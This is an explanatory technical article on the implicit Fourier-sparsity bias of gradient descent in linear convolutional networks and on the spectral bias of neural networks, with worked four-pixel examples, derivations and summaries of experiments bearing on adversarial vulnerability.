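# Fourier sparsity of linear convolutional networks and the spectral bias of neural networks: two results and what each implies for adversarial vulnerability

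## What does "frequency" mean for an image, and what does it mean for a function?

Researchers who study neural networks use "frequency" for two different quantities. Image frequency describes how fast values change from one pixel to the next within a picture, while response frequency describes how fast a network's output changes as the whole picture changes. A well-known result from 2018 concerns image frequency in linear convolutional networks, which are a simplified form of the networks that recognise images. Another, from 2019, concerns response frequency and a phenomenon called spectral bias. People often treat the two results as one, and the mistake matters most for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies even though they differ so little from an ordinary picture that a person would hardly notice.

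### Images, classifiers and training

A greyscale image with D pixels is a list of D brightness values, which makes it a vector x with D entries, or equally a single point in a space of D dimensions. The digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Four pixels in a row are enough to do the arithmetic by hand:

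x = (3.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5)

A classifier is a function f from such vectors to a score. If the score lies above some threshold, usually zero, the classifier assigns the image to one class, and otherwise to the other. The simplest classifier is linear. It has one weight per pixel, and the score is the inner product of the weights with the image,

f(x) = ⟨β, x⟩ = β₀x₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃,

where the weight vector β is the linear predictor. With β = (1, −1, 1, −1), the four-pixel image scores 3.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4.

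A neural network computes its score in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. In a convolutional layer, a single set of weights, the filter, slides along the image and yields one weighted sum at each position. Ordinary networks then apply a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear convolutional network has convolutional layers and a final linear layer, but no nonlinear functions. Because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, the network's score is a single weighted sum of the pixels, with weights β.

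Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how badly the network's scores match the labels of some example images. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly changing all the weights by a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and the one that training reaches depends on the procedure. Researchers call a procedure's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others its implicit bias (or implicit regularization).

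The four-pixel image is enough to produce an implicit bias. Suppose it is the only training example, with a target score of 4 and squared-error loss. The vector (1, −1, 1, −1) fits exactly, and so do infinitely many others. But the gradient of this loss is always a multiple of x, so gradient descent that starts from β = 0 can reach only multiples of x. It ends at (4/15)x, roughly (0.93, 0.13, 0.40, 0.13), which is the shortest vector that fits, even though the loss has no term that favors short vectors.

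Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* that changing the optimisation method changes the bias, even if the model stays the same. Changing only how the model is written can also change the bias. A linear network with several layers can express the same predictors β as a network with one layer, but gradient descent may arrive at a different β.

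### How large is a small change?

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an input that changes the model's decision. Three norms are commonly used to measure its size. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. The table compares two changes to the four-pixel image, with β = (1, −1, 1, −1) as before.

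| δ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Change in score, ⟨β, δ⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two changes have the same Euclidean length, but the one that touches every pixel has twice the ℓ1 norm of the other and half the ℓ∞ norm. If the threshold were 3.7, subtracting that change would lower the score from 4 to 3.6 and reverse the decision. Subtracting the other would lower the score only to 3.8, leaving the decision unchanged.

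A statement about robustness means little unless it specifies the norm. A typical limit in image experiments is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, which lets an attacker change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range. The norm also affects what a network learns when it is trained against such attacks. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), training against ℓ∞ attacks made the output sensitive to fewer pixels, and larger attacks strengthened this effect. Training against ℓ2 attacks did not have this effect. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives separate guarantees for the two norms, even for linear classifiers.

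### The frequencies inside one image

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a list of D numbers as the amplitudes of D waves. Gunasekar and colleagues use the version

x̂ₘ = (1/√D) Σₚ xₚ e^(−2πi·mp/D), for m = 0, 1, …, D − 1,

where p runs over the pixel positions and the hat marks the transformed list. The exponential packs a cosine and a sine into one complex number, e^(−iθ) = cos θ − i sin θ, and m counts the cycles that the wave completes across the image. With four pixels the factor in front is 1/2 and the exponential only takes the values 1, −i, −1 and i:

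- x̂₀ = (3.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 3
- x̂₁ = (3.5 − 0.5i − 1.5 + 0.5i)/2 = 1
- x̂₂ = (3.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 2
- x̂₃ = (3.5 + 0.5i − 1.5 − 0.5i)/2 = 1

Hence x̂ = (3, 1, 2, 1). DFT coefficients are generally complex, but these are real because the second and fourth pixels are equal, which makes the imaginary parts cancel.

The coefficient 3 belongs to the flat pattern and reflects the average brightness. The 2 belongs to the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), which flips at every pixel, the fastest change that a row of pixels can hold. The two 1s belong together. On four pixels a wave with three cycles takes the same values as a wave with one cycle running backwards, so m = 1 and m = 3 jointly describe one slow wave. (The list therefore runs low, middle, high, middle, which is easy to misread.) Added up, the patterns return the image:

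x = 1.5·(1, 1, 1, 1) + 1·(1, 0, −1, 0) + 1·(1, −1, 1, −1)

Image frequency is how quickly the values in these patterns change from one pixel to the next. The same idea applies to a real photograph, where the pixels form a grid and the waves run along both rows and columns, and to anything else that has one number per pixel, such as a perturbation or a weight vector. The DFT of β = (1, −1, 1, −1) is (0, 0, 2, 0). This β is Fourier-sparse, meaning that few of its DFT coefficients are non-zero, and its only non-zero coefficient is at the highest possible image frequency.

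Software libraries often leave out the factor 1/√D. With the factor in place, the DFT amounts to a change of axes. The D waves, scaled to unit length, are perpendicular to one another, and x̂ lists the coordinates of the same vector along them. Such a change leaves lengths and inner products alone, so for any weight vector and any perturbation

⟨β, δ⟩ = ⟨β̂, δ̂⟩.

With complex entries, the inner product multiplies each entry of one vector by the complex conjugate of the matching entry of the other. We can check the identity by writing out the right-hand side and collecting the terms that contain βₚ and δ_q. Their common factor is (1/D) Σₘ e^(−2πi·m(p−q)/D). When p = q, every term of that sum is 1, so the factor equals 1. Otherwise the terms spread evenly around a circle and cancel. In the example, ⟨β̂, x̂⟩ = 2 · 2 = 4, the same score as the pixel calculation. The squared length of x is 12.25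 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 15 over pixels and 9 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 15 over frequencies.

The DFT does change the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. The image has a pixel-ℓ1 norm of 6 and a Fourier-ℓ1 norm (the ℓ1 norm of its DFT coefficients) of 7. Its ℓ∞ norm falls from 3.5 to 3. The DFT changes the two perturbations in the table more sharply. The perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) changes every pixel, but its DFT, (0, 0, 0.2, 0), has only one nonzero coefficient. The DFT spreads a change to any single pixel across all frequencies, so (0.2, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

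### The frequencies of a function

Response frequency belongs to a function f on the whole space of possible images, and it comes from a different Fourier transform. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, write it as

f̃(k) = ∫ f(x) e^(−ik·x) dx.

Here x stands for an entire image, and the formula integrates over all of input space rather than summing over pixel positions. The frequency k is a vector with as many entries as the image has pixels.

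The basic wave is f(x) = sin(k·x), where k·x is the inner product of k with the image x. As the image moves in the direction of k, the output rises and falls, completing one cycle every 2π/|k| of distance, where |k| is the length of k. The output stays constant when the image moves at right angles to k. The length of k therefore determines how quickly the output oscillates, and its direction determines which combination of pixels the output depends on.

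Because k has one entry per pixel, it also has a DFT and its own image frequency, both independent of its length. For example, k = 0.01·(1, −1, 1, −1) has the highest possible image frequency, but |k| is 0.02, so the image must change by about 314 units for the output to complete one cycle. In contrast, k = 100·(1, 1, 1, 1) is flat as a picture, but |k| is 200, so a cycle takes about 0.03 units. Both functions return roughly 0.04 on the four-pixel image. Brightening every pixel by 0.004 lowers the second function's output to −1 and leaves the first's unchanged.

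Rahaman and colleagues used a related wave with MNIST, sin(k‖x‖), where k is now a single number and ‖x‖ is the length of the image vector. They added this wave to the labels as noise and left the images unchanged. Noise of high response frequency makes the target output vary rapidly from one image to another, regardless of how grainy the images are.

### The distinction that Xu and colleagues drew

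Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguished two meanings of "frequency" before presenting any results. In the September 2019 version of *Frequency Principle*, they wrote that their principle concerns "response frequency NOT image (or input) frequency". They defined image frequency in terms of a picture's brightness as a function of position on a two-dimensional surface. A picture of constant brightness has only the zero frequency, and a sharp edge contributes high frequencies.

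Their example of response frequency is a classifier for MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. The classifier is a function of 784 pixel values, f(x₁, …, x₇₈₄), whose output is 0 or 1, so its Fourier transform has 784 frequency coordinates, k₁ to k₇₈₄. Frequency along kⱼ measures how fast the output changes with the brightness of pixel j. They wrote that if f has strong components at large kⱼ, a small change to that pixel might change the output a great deal, as in adversarial examples.

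A data set contains only finitely many images, so the integral over input space needs a practical substitute. In the final version of the paper, Xu and colleagues define the response frequencies of a function g from n training images as

ĝ(k) = (1/n) Σₛ g(xₛ) e^(−2πi k·xₛ),

where xₛ is now the whole of the s-th image. The DFT of a picture sums over the pixels of one image. This transform sums over images. As n grows it approaches an integral in which each region of input space counts in proportion to how often the data fall there, so the response frequencies that an experimenter measures depend on the data as well as on the function.

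In a later survey, *Overview Frequency Principle/Spectral Bias in Deep Learning* (2024), three of the same researchers, Xu, Zhang and Luo, remark that the word *frequency* "often causes confusion in image classification problems", and stress that the frequency domain for MNIST has 784 dimensions, not two. Even two sample points per dimension would require 2⁷⁸⁴ evaluations, a number with 237 digits, so experimenters look at a few directions or at coarse averages instead.

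The two meanings coincide when a network learns a single picture, taking the two coordinates of a pixel as input and returning the brightness there. The picture is then the target function, so its image frequencies are also response frequencies. Xu, Zhang and Luo show a network learning a photograph of a cameraman in this way, coarse shapes first and detail later. The two meanings differ for an image classifier, because its input is the whole picture.

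*Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) makes the same distinction but uses the terms "spatial frequency" and "responsive frequency or function frequency".

In the first result, Gunasekar and colleagues proved, under assumptions about how training converges, that gradient descent on a linear convolutional network with filters as wide as the input is biased towards linear predictors β with few non-zero DFT coefficients. Those coefficients can lie at low or high image frequencies. The second result is that neural networks tend to fit the low response frequencies of their target function before the high ones. Rahaman and colleagues named this tendency spectral bias, and Xu and colleagues, who found it independently, named it the frequency principle.

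## Why do linear convolutional networks learn weights with few frequencies?

A fully connected linear network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, can produce exactly the same predictors β as a linear convolutional network. But many predictors classify the training data correctly, and Gunasekar and colleagues showed that gradient descent leads the two networks to different ones. The fully connected network converges to the β with the smallest ordinary length (ℓ2 norm), while a two-layer convolutional network converges to the β with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm. Minimizing the Fourier-ℓ1 norm tends to make most of β's DFT coefficients exactly zero.

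### The training problem

The training data are images xₛ with labels yₛ, each +1 or −1. The product yₛ⟨β, xₛ⟩ is the margin of an image. It is positive when β puts the image in the right class, and it grows as the score moves further from zero. Gunasekar and colleagues assume that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some β gives every image a positive margin. The loss is exponential:

loss = Σₛ exp(−yₛ⟨β, xₛ⟩).

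No finite β brings this loss to zero. If β classifies every image correctly, then 2β has a lower loss and 10β a lower one still, so training lengthens β for as long as it runs. Lengthening β does not change any decision, so the theorems are about the direction β converges to.

The convolutional network has L layers. Each of the first L − 1 applies one filter w to its input h by the rule

(new h)_d = (1/√D) Σₖ wₖ h_{d+k},

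where positions beyond the last pixel wrap round to the first. This makes the convolution circular. The filter is full-width: it has D weights, as many as the image has pixels. The last layer is an ordinary weighted sum with D weights of its own. The analysis treats an image as a single row of pixels, but it carries over directly to two-dimensional images. Gunasekar and colleagues expect similar behavior if zeros, instead of wrapped pixels, fill the space beyond the edge.

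### The theorems and their assumptions

The proofs take several facts about training for granted:

- The loss tends to zero.
- The weights converge in direction, and the β they converge to gives every training image a positive margin.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to β converges in direction.
- For convolutional networks only, the phase of every DFT coefficient of β converges. The phase is the angle φ in the form r·e^(iφ) of a complex number. The condition covers even those coefficients that vanish in comparison with the others.

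The results also assume limits on the step size and exclude a negligible set of data sets and starting weights. These assumptions make it possible to analyze where training ends up without first proving whether it converges, which is difficult because the loss is not convex in the weights.

Given all this, a fully connected network of any depth converges in direction to the solution of

minimise ‖β‖₂ subject to yₛ⟨β, xₛ⟩ ≥ 1 for every s.

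This is the ℓ2 maximum-margin predictor, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine, and adding layers does not change it. Minimising the length while holding every margin at 1 or more gives the same direction as fixing the length and maximising the smallest margin.

A convolutional network with two layers converges in direction to the solution of

minimise ‖β̂‖₁ subject to the same constraints.

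With L layers, the quantity to minimise becomes

‖β̂‖_{2/L} = (Σₘ |β̂ₘ|^(2/L))^(L/2),

and the theorem is weaker. For L > 2 it places the limit at a first-order stationary point of this problem, which need not be the minimum.

### How a convolution produces the Fourier-ℓ1 norm

The two-layer case shows the mechanism. Let u be the filter, v the weights of the last layer and h the output of the convolution. The DFT of h is

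ĥₘ = (1/D) Σ_d Σₖ uₖ x_{d+k} e^(−2πi·md/D).

Writing q for d + k splits the double sum into a product:

ĥₘ = [(1/√D) Σₖ uₖ e^(2πi·mk/D)] · [(1/√D) Σ_q x_q e^(−2πi·mq/D)].

The right-hand bracket is x̂ₘ, and the left-hand one is the complex conjugate of ûₘ. The network's score is the inner product of h and v. Since the DFT preserves inner products, we can read off the predictor frequency by frequency:

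β̂ₘ = ûₘ v̂ₘ.

With L layers, β̂ₘ is the product of L Fourier coefficients, one from each layer, whereas each pixel entry of β depends on all the weights in every layer. A network whose coefficients multiply separately like this is called diagonal, so a linear convolutional network is a diagonal network after the DFT. Gradient descent takes the same steps in either set of axes, because the DFT keeps the axes perpendicular and preserves their scale.

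The next ingredient is a property of the exponential loss. As the weights grow, the images with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, since exp(−10) is already about 22,000 times as large as exp(−20). After long training, the weights are essentially the sum of many updates that all point in nearly the same direction. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the limiting direction must then satisfy the first-order conditions for

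minimise ‖u‖₂² + ‖v‖₂² subject to every margin being at least 1.

The loss contains no penalty on large weights, yet training reaches the solution that such a penalty would have produced. The argument for this requires the network to be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies β by a fixed power of that constant. An L-layer linear network meets this condition, since doubling every weight multiplies β by 2^L.

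It remains to work out what this squared cost on the weights means for β. At each frequency the network must split β̂ₘ into two factors, and the cheapest split follows from (|ûₘ| − |v̂ₘ|)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to

|ûₘ|² + |v̂ₘ|² ≥ 2|ûₘ v̂ₘ| = 2|β̂ₘ|.

The two sides are equal when the factors have the same size. For example, the squares of the factors sum to 18 when 9 is written as 3 × 3, but to 82 when it is written as 9 × 1. Adding the minimum sums of squares over all frequencies gives 2‖β̂‖₁. For L layers, the same reasoning gives L Σₘ |β̂ₘ|^(2/L).

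In a fully connected network, the weights of different layers are not paired by frequency. A two-layer network can produce β with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, 2‖β‖₂, by using a single hidden unit. With L layers, the smallest sum is L‖β‖₂^(2/L). This also increases with ‖β‖₂, so depth does not affect which β minimizes it.

The difference between the two norms explains the zeros. With a squared penalty, raising a coefficient from 0 to 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the penalty, so the best β uses a little of every frequency that helps. With an absolute-value penalty, the first 0.01 adds as much as any later 0.01, so the best β gives a coefficient of zero to any frequency that adds less to the margins per unit than another does.

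This derivation leaves a gap because the first-order conditions on the weights also hold at some poor solutions. Suppose û and v̂ are both exactly zero at some frequency. The gradient for each contains the other as a factor, so both gradients vanish and the frequency stays at zero, however useful it would be. Gunasekar and colleagues close the gap for two layers by following the training steps. If ẑ is the DFT of the negative gradient with respect to β and η is the step size, a step changes ûₘ by η ẑₘ times the conjugate of v̂ₘ, and changes v̂ₘ by η ẑₘ times the conjugate of ûₘ. Each factor therefore grows in proportion to the other, at a rate set by |ẑₘ|. The factors at a frequency with a larger |ẑₘ| in the limit eventually exceed those at a frequency with a smaller |ẑₘ| by an arbitrarily large factor. Random starting weights are almost never exactly zero, so the frequencies with the highest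 rate end up with all of β.

### Two predictors for the four-pixel image

Suppose the only training example is the image x = (3.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5), with label +1. Up to scale, the fully connected network learns x/15, the shortest vector β with ⟨β, x⟩ ≥ 1.

For the convolutional network we need x̂ = (3, 1, 2, 1). A unit of β̂₀ adds 3 to the score, a unit of β̂₂ adds 2, and a unit of β̂₁ or β̂₃ adds 1. The score therefore cannot exceed 3‖β̂‖₁, so a score of 1 requires a Fourier-ℓ1 norm of at least 1/3. Only β̂ = (1/3, 0, 0, 0) gives a score of 1 with a norm of 1/3. Over pixels this is β = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which means the network has learned to measure average brightness.

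| β | β̂ | Score on x | Fully connected cost, 2‖β‖₂ | Convolutional cost, 2‖β̂‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/15 ≈ (0.23, 0.03, 0.10, 0.03) | (0.20, 0.07, 0.13, 0.07) | 1 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | (1/3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both predictors classify the image correctly with the same score. Each is the cheaper one in its own network.

### Few frequencies, at either end of the scale

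The frequency that survived in this example was the lowest one, and it would be easy to conclude that convolutional networks are biased towards low image frequencies. Changing two signs in the image is enough to refute this. Let

x′ = (3.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5).

Raw brightness is never negative, but negative values are common after subtracting the average image of the training set. The DFT of x′ is (2, 1, 3, 1). The largest coefficient now belongs to the highest image frequency, the pattern that flips at every pixel. The network therefore learns that frequency, and the same calculation gives β̂ = (0, 0, 1/3, 0), or β = (1/6, −1/6, 1/6, −1/6).

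The bias towards few frequencies does not favour low ones. For any data set whose images have an even number D of pixels in a row, flipping the sign of every second pixel moves each DFT coefficient by D/2 places, which exchanges the lowest frequency with the highest. If we do this to every training image and to β, the margins and ‖β̂‖₁ stay the same. So for every such data set that leads the network to a low-frequency predictor, there is another that leads it to a high-frequency predictor with the same margins.

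With two classes, a frequency with a large amplitude is useful only if its coefficient differs between the classes. For example, we can keep x with its label +1 and add the image (1, 2.5, 0, 2.5) with label −1. The new image's DFT is (3, 0.5, −2, 0.5). The flat pattern has the largest coefficient in both images, but that coefficient is 3 in each, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The highest frequency does, because its coefficient is 2 in x and −2 in the new image. Among predictors that give both images a margin of 1, the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm is 1/2, and only β̂ = (0, 0, 1/2, 0), or β = (1/4, −1/4, 1/4, −1/4), attains it.

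We can check this with the general conditions for a minimum. They require non-negative multipliers αₛ, non-zero only for images whose margin is exactly 1, such that all coefficients of Σₛ αₛ yₛ x̂ₛ have absolute value at most 1. Where β̂ₘ is not zero, the coefficient must have absolute value exactly 1 and the same phase as β̂ₘ. With both multipliers equal to 1/4, the flat pattern cancels out and the sum is (0, 0.125, 1, 0.125), as required.

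With N training images, there is always a minimiser of the Fourier-ℓ1 norm that uses at most N frequencies, counting each frequency and its negative as one. If we fix the phases of any minimiser, its amplitudes solve a linear programme with N constraints, which always has a solution with at most N non-zero entries. This limit is strong for ten images of 784 pixels each, but it has no effect for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. Minimising the norm may still leave many coefficients at zero in that case.

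### Deeper networks

For L > 2 the exponent 2/L is below 1, and Gunasekar and colleagues describe the resulting bias as more aggressively sparse. The penalty now rises infinitely steeply at zero. With three layers, it is proportional to Σₘ |β̂ₘ|^(2/3). Suppose the predictor for the single image x starts at β̂ = (0, 0, 1/2, 0). It scores 1 using only the highest frequency, but the flat pattern could give the same score with a smaller penalty. Increasing β̂₀ from 0 to 0.001 adds 0.003 to the score and allows β̂₂ to fall by 0.0015. The increase in β̂₀ adds 0.01 to the sum, while the decrease in β̂₂ removes only about 0.0013, so the penalty rises. In a two-layer network, the same change would add 0.001 to the sum of absolute values and remove 0.0015, so the penalty would fall.

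Small steps away from a single frequency therefore never pay when L > 2, whichever frequency it is. The first-order conditions reflect this by placing no requirement at all on the frequencies where β̂ₘ = 0. For the image x, all three of these predictors are stationary:

- β̂ = (1/3, 0, 0, 0), the flat pattern and the true minimum
- β̂ = (0, 0, 1/2, 0), the fastest pattern
- β̂ = (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2), the slow wave

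The theorem does not determine which stationary point training reaches. The conditions allow a predictor that uses every frequency, with β̂ₘ proportional to 1/x̂ₘ³. This predictor has the largest penalty among those with non-negative coefficients and a score of 1, and gradient descent would reach it only from specially chosen starting weights. So for deep networks, the stationary points that training is likely to find are sparse, but stationarity alone does not guarantee sparsity.

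The starting weights can decide the outcome. Suppose that the three layers start with the same DFT coefficients, (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1), and that the steps are very small. Each layer's coefficient aₘ then grows at a rate proportional to x̂ₘaₘ², because the other two layers contribute a factor of aₘ each. In a suitably rescaled training time τ,

aₘ(τ) = 1/(1/aₘ(0) − x̂ₘτ),

which becomes infinite at τ = 1/(aₘ(0)·x̂ₘ). The frequency with the largest product of starting weight and image coefficient gets there first. The product is 0.3 for the flat pattern and 0.4 for the fastest pattern, so the network converges to the fastest pattern, despite its higher cost. A two-layer network with the same starting coefficients would converge to the flat pattern. There the growth is exponential, and the higher rate makes up for any head start.

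### How far the result holds in practice

Several of the original assumptions are unnecessary, at least under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) use gradient flow to recover the results for convolutional and diagonal networks with fewer convergence assumptions. They object that nobody can test such assumptions before training, and that gradient descent on linear networks is known to miss the global minimum from some starting weights.

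The assumption that the weights converge in direction has also been proved in some settings. According to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Ji and Telgarsky proved it in 2020 for gradient flow on a broad class of homogeneous networks that have separated the training data. Cai and colleagues extend the proof to many nearly homogeneous networks, and to gradient descent with large steps under further conditions, provided the loss is already small enough. The limiting direction in their result satisfies the first-order conditions of a margin problem over the weights. This does not by itself imply Fourier sparsity in a nonlinear network, because no single β describes the whole function.

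A more practical difficulty is that the theorems describe networks trained for an infinite time. Faghri (2022), in *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, trained two-layer linear convolutional networks on synthetic separable data and compared them with the exact minimiser of the Fourier-ℓ1 norm. The trained networks fell slightly short of it. Tuning the scale of the starting weights removed the gap when the inputs had two dimensions, but a suitable scale was harder to find with 100 dimensions. Faghri ruled out rounding error and coding mistakes, and attributes the gap to finite training time, together with the starting scale and the learning rate. He also allows that the original theory might lack a condition.

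The four-pixel image shows how large such a gap can be. Let both layers start with every DFT coefficient equal to ε, and train on x alone with very small steps. The growth rates 3, 1, 2 and 1 then give

β̂ = ε²·(g³, g, g², g),

where g starts at 1 and increases throughout training. The fastest pattern's coefficient is 1/g of the flat one's. With ε = 0.1, the network reaches a score of 10, and a loss of about 0.00005, when g is 6.7. Most people would stop training there, but the coefficient that should vanish is still 15% as large as the one that should remain. To bring it down to 1%, the score would have to reach about 30,000. The loss would then be e^(−30,000), far smaller than any positive number in a computer's standard arithmetic. Starting from ε = 0.001 instead gives 0.7% at a score of 10. In practice, then, small starting weights do much more for sparsity than long training does.

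The starting scale matters even more with squared-error loss, because training then stops at finite weights. If the target score for x is 4 and ε is 0.1, the fastest pattern's coefficient ends at 21% of the flat one's. Yun and colleagues prove that gradient flow in this setting minimises a quantity between a weighted ℓ1 norm and a weighted ℓ2 norm of β̂. Small starting weights bring it close to the ℓ1 norm, which produces sparse solutions, and large ones bring it close to the ℓ2 norm, which does not. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) study training with realistic step sizes, including stochastic gradient descent with random batches. They find that finite steps act like a change in the starting weights, an effect that disappears as the steps shrink. Their networks are diagonal over the original inputs and have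 real weights, so the result applies to convolutional networks only by analogy.

Practical convolutional layers apply many filters in parallel, and each filter's output is called a channel. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculated the smallest squared weight norm with which a two-layer network of this kind can produce a given β. For greyscale images, extra output channels don't change this minimum, so with full-width filters it remains 2‖β̂‖₁. For colour images and enough output channels, the minimum groups the coefficients of the different colours at each frequency, which favours predictors that use the same few frequencies in every colour. Filter width matters far more. If a filter covers only one pixel, the minimum is proportional to ‖β‖₂ and the preference for sparsity disappears.

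Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks*, replaced the shifts of an ordinary convolution with other symmetries, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Each finite group of symmetries has its own version of the Fourier transform, in which the coefficients can be matrices. Under convergence assumptions comparable to the original ones, they proved that training again leads to a stationary point of a sparsity-inducing penalty, now on the singular values of those matrices. The bias towards few coefficients remains even though, for many of these groups, the coefficients have no natural order from slow to fast. Lawrence and colleagues also note that a predictor with few Fourier coefficients must put weight on many of the original inputs. For example, both convolutional predictors of the four-pixel images have a weight of 1/6 or −1/6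 on every pixel.

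## Why do networks fit slowly varying functions first?

The theorems on linear convolutional networks describe the limit of training as time goes to infinity. Spectral bias concerns the order in which a network fits the parts of its target during training. For example, if the target is sin(x) + sin(2x), a typical network first produces something close to sin(x) and fits the faster wave later. The first evidence came from functions of one variable, where the Fourier transform takes little computation.

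### Sums of sine waves

Rahaman and colleagues built a target function from ten sine waves that complete 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 cycles between 0 and 1. They sampled it at 200 evenly spaced points and trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units for 80,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent, using all the samples at every step. Every 100 steps, they measured the amplitude of the network's output at each of the ten frequencies and divided it by the target's amplitude. The slow waves reached their full amplitude first, on average over ten runs with different random phases.

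The network still learned the waves in order from slowest to fastest in a second version of the experiment, where the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The fastest wave now contributed a hundred times as much squared error as the slowest, which suggests that gradient descent does not simply remove the largest errors first.

Rahaman and colleagues next tested networks that had finished training. They moved all the weights a fixed distance in a random direction, averaged the result over 100 such directions, and compared the output's amplitudes before and after. The fast waves lost much more of their amplitude than the slow ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that a fast wave requires many weights to be finely tuned together, so only a small volume of weight space produces one.

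"On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks" tested the bias indirectly on MNIST by adding a radial wave, β sin(k‖x‖), to the labels as noise. The networks were trained on two classes of digits, labelled 0 and 1, and validation error was measured against the clean labels. If networks fit slow functions first, fast noise should leave an early period in which the network has learned the digits but not yet the noise. With fast noise, the validation error dipped early and then rose, and its lowest value hardly depended on the amplitude of the noise. Slow noise did more damage, because the network fitted it along with the digits.

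A follow-up replaced sine waves with similar functions defined on the training images, which have a natural order from slowly to rapidly varying. The network matched the clean target at around the 200th iteration, when validation error was lowest, and fitted the rapidly varying components of the noise only later.

### Measurements with unaltered labels

Xu and colleagues pointed out that this noise contaminates the labels and that the MNIST test covered only one fully connected network with squared-error loss. They devised two methods that don't alter the training data.

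The projection method looks at a single direction in input space, the one along which the training images vary most. Each image then has one coordinate, its position along that direction, and a one-dimensional Fourier transform of the labels against position is easy to compute. The same transform of the network's outputs gives the relative error at each frequency k,

|ĥₖ − ŷₖ| / |ŷₖ|,

where here ŷ and ĥ are the transforms of the labels and of the outputs. Xu and colleagues tracked this error for a fully connected network on MNIST and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Low frequencies converged first in both, and they saw similar behaviour for other directions and other output units. Still, one direction is a very thin slice of a space with 784 or 3,072 dimensions.

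The filtering method covers all directions at once but divides the frequencies into only two groups. It replaces the label of each image by a weighted average over the whole training set, where image j counts towards image i with weight

exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2δ).

This average is the low-frequency part of the label, and the remainder the high-frequency part. For an image with label 1, the average might be 0.9 and the remainder 0.1 if most of its neighbours also have label 1. If the image is an oddly written digit among images of another class, the average might be 0.2 and the remainder 0.8. Xu and colleagues split the network's outputs in the same way and compared the errors of the two parts over a large range of δ. The error of the low-frequency part fell much faster in a fully connected network on MNIST, in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and in VGG16, a convolutional network with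 16 layers.

Other iterative methods can do the opposite. Xu and colleagues solved Poisson's equation, a standard equation of physics, with a neural network and with the classical Jacobi method. The network got the slowly varying components of the solution right first, while the Jacobi method started with the rapidly varying ones. Running the network briefly and then starting the Jacobi method from its answer was quicker than using either alone.

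The bias helps a network to generalise only if the target consists mostly of slow components. Xu and colleagues found that low response frequencies dominate the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in every direction they examined. The parity function, by contrast, multiplies together a list of 1s and −1s, so changing any single entry reverses the output. With ten entries there are 1,024 possible inputs, and a random sample of 200 contains spurious slow patterns, an effect called aliasing. A network trained on such a sample fitted these patterns and predicted poorly on the full set of inputs.

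### The Fourier transform of a ReLU network

Rahaman and colleagues' first explanation starts from the shape of the functions that ReLU networks compute. Such a function consists of flat pieces joined at creases. In one dimension it is a line that bends at points x₁, x₂ and so on, with its slope changing by cⱼ at xⱼ. If the function is zero outside some interval, integrating by parts twice gives

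f̃(k) = −(1/k²) Σⱼ cⱼ e^(−ikxⱼ).

The amplitude at frequency k is therefore at most the total change of slope divided by k², so a network's slope must change a great deal in total to produce a fast wave. For example, a zigzag that swings between −1 and 1 and completes m cycles over a unit interval has slopes of 4m and −4m. It turns 2m times, and its slope changes by 8m at each turn, for a total of 16m². That total is 400 for five cycles and 40,000 for fifty.

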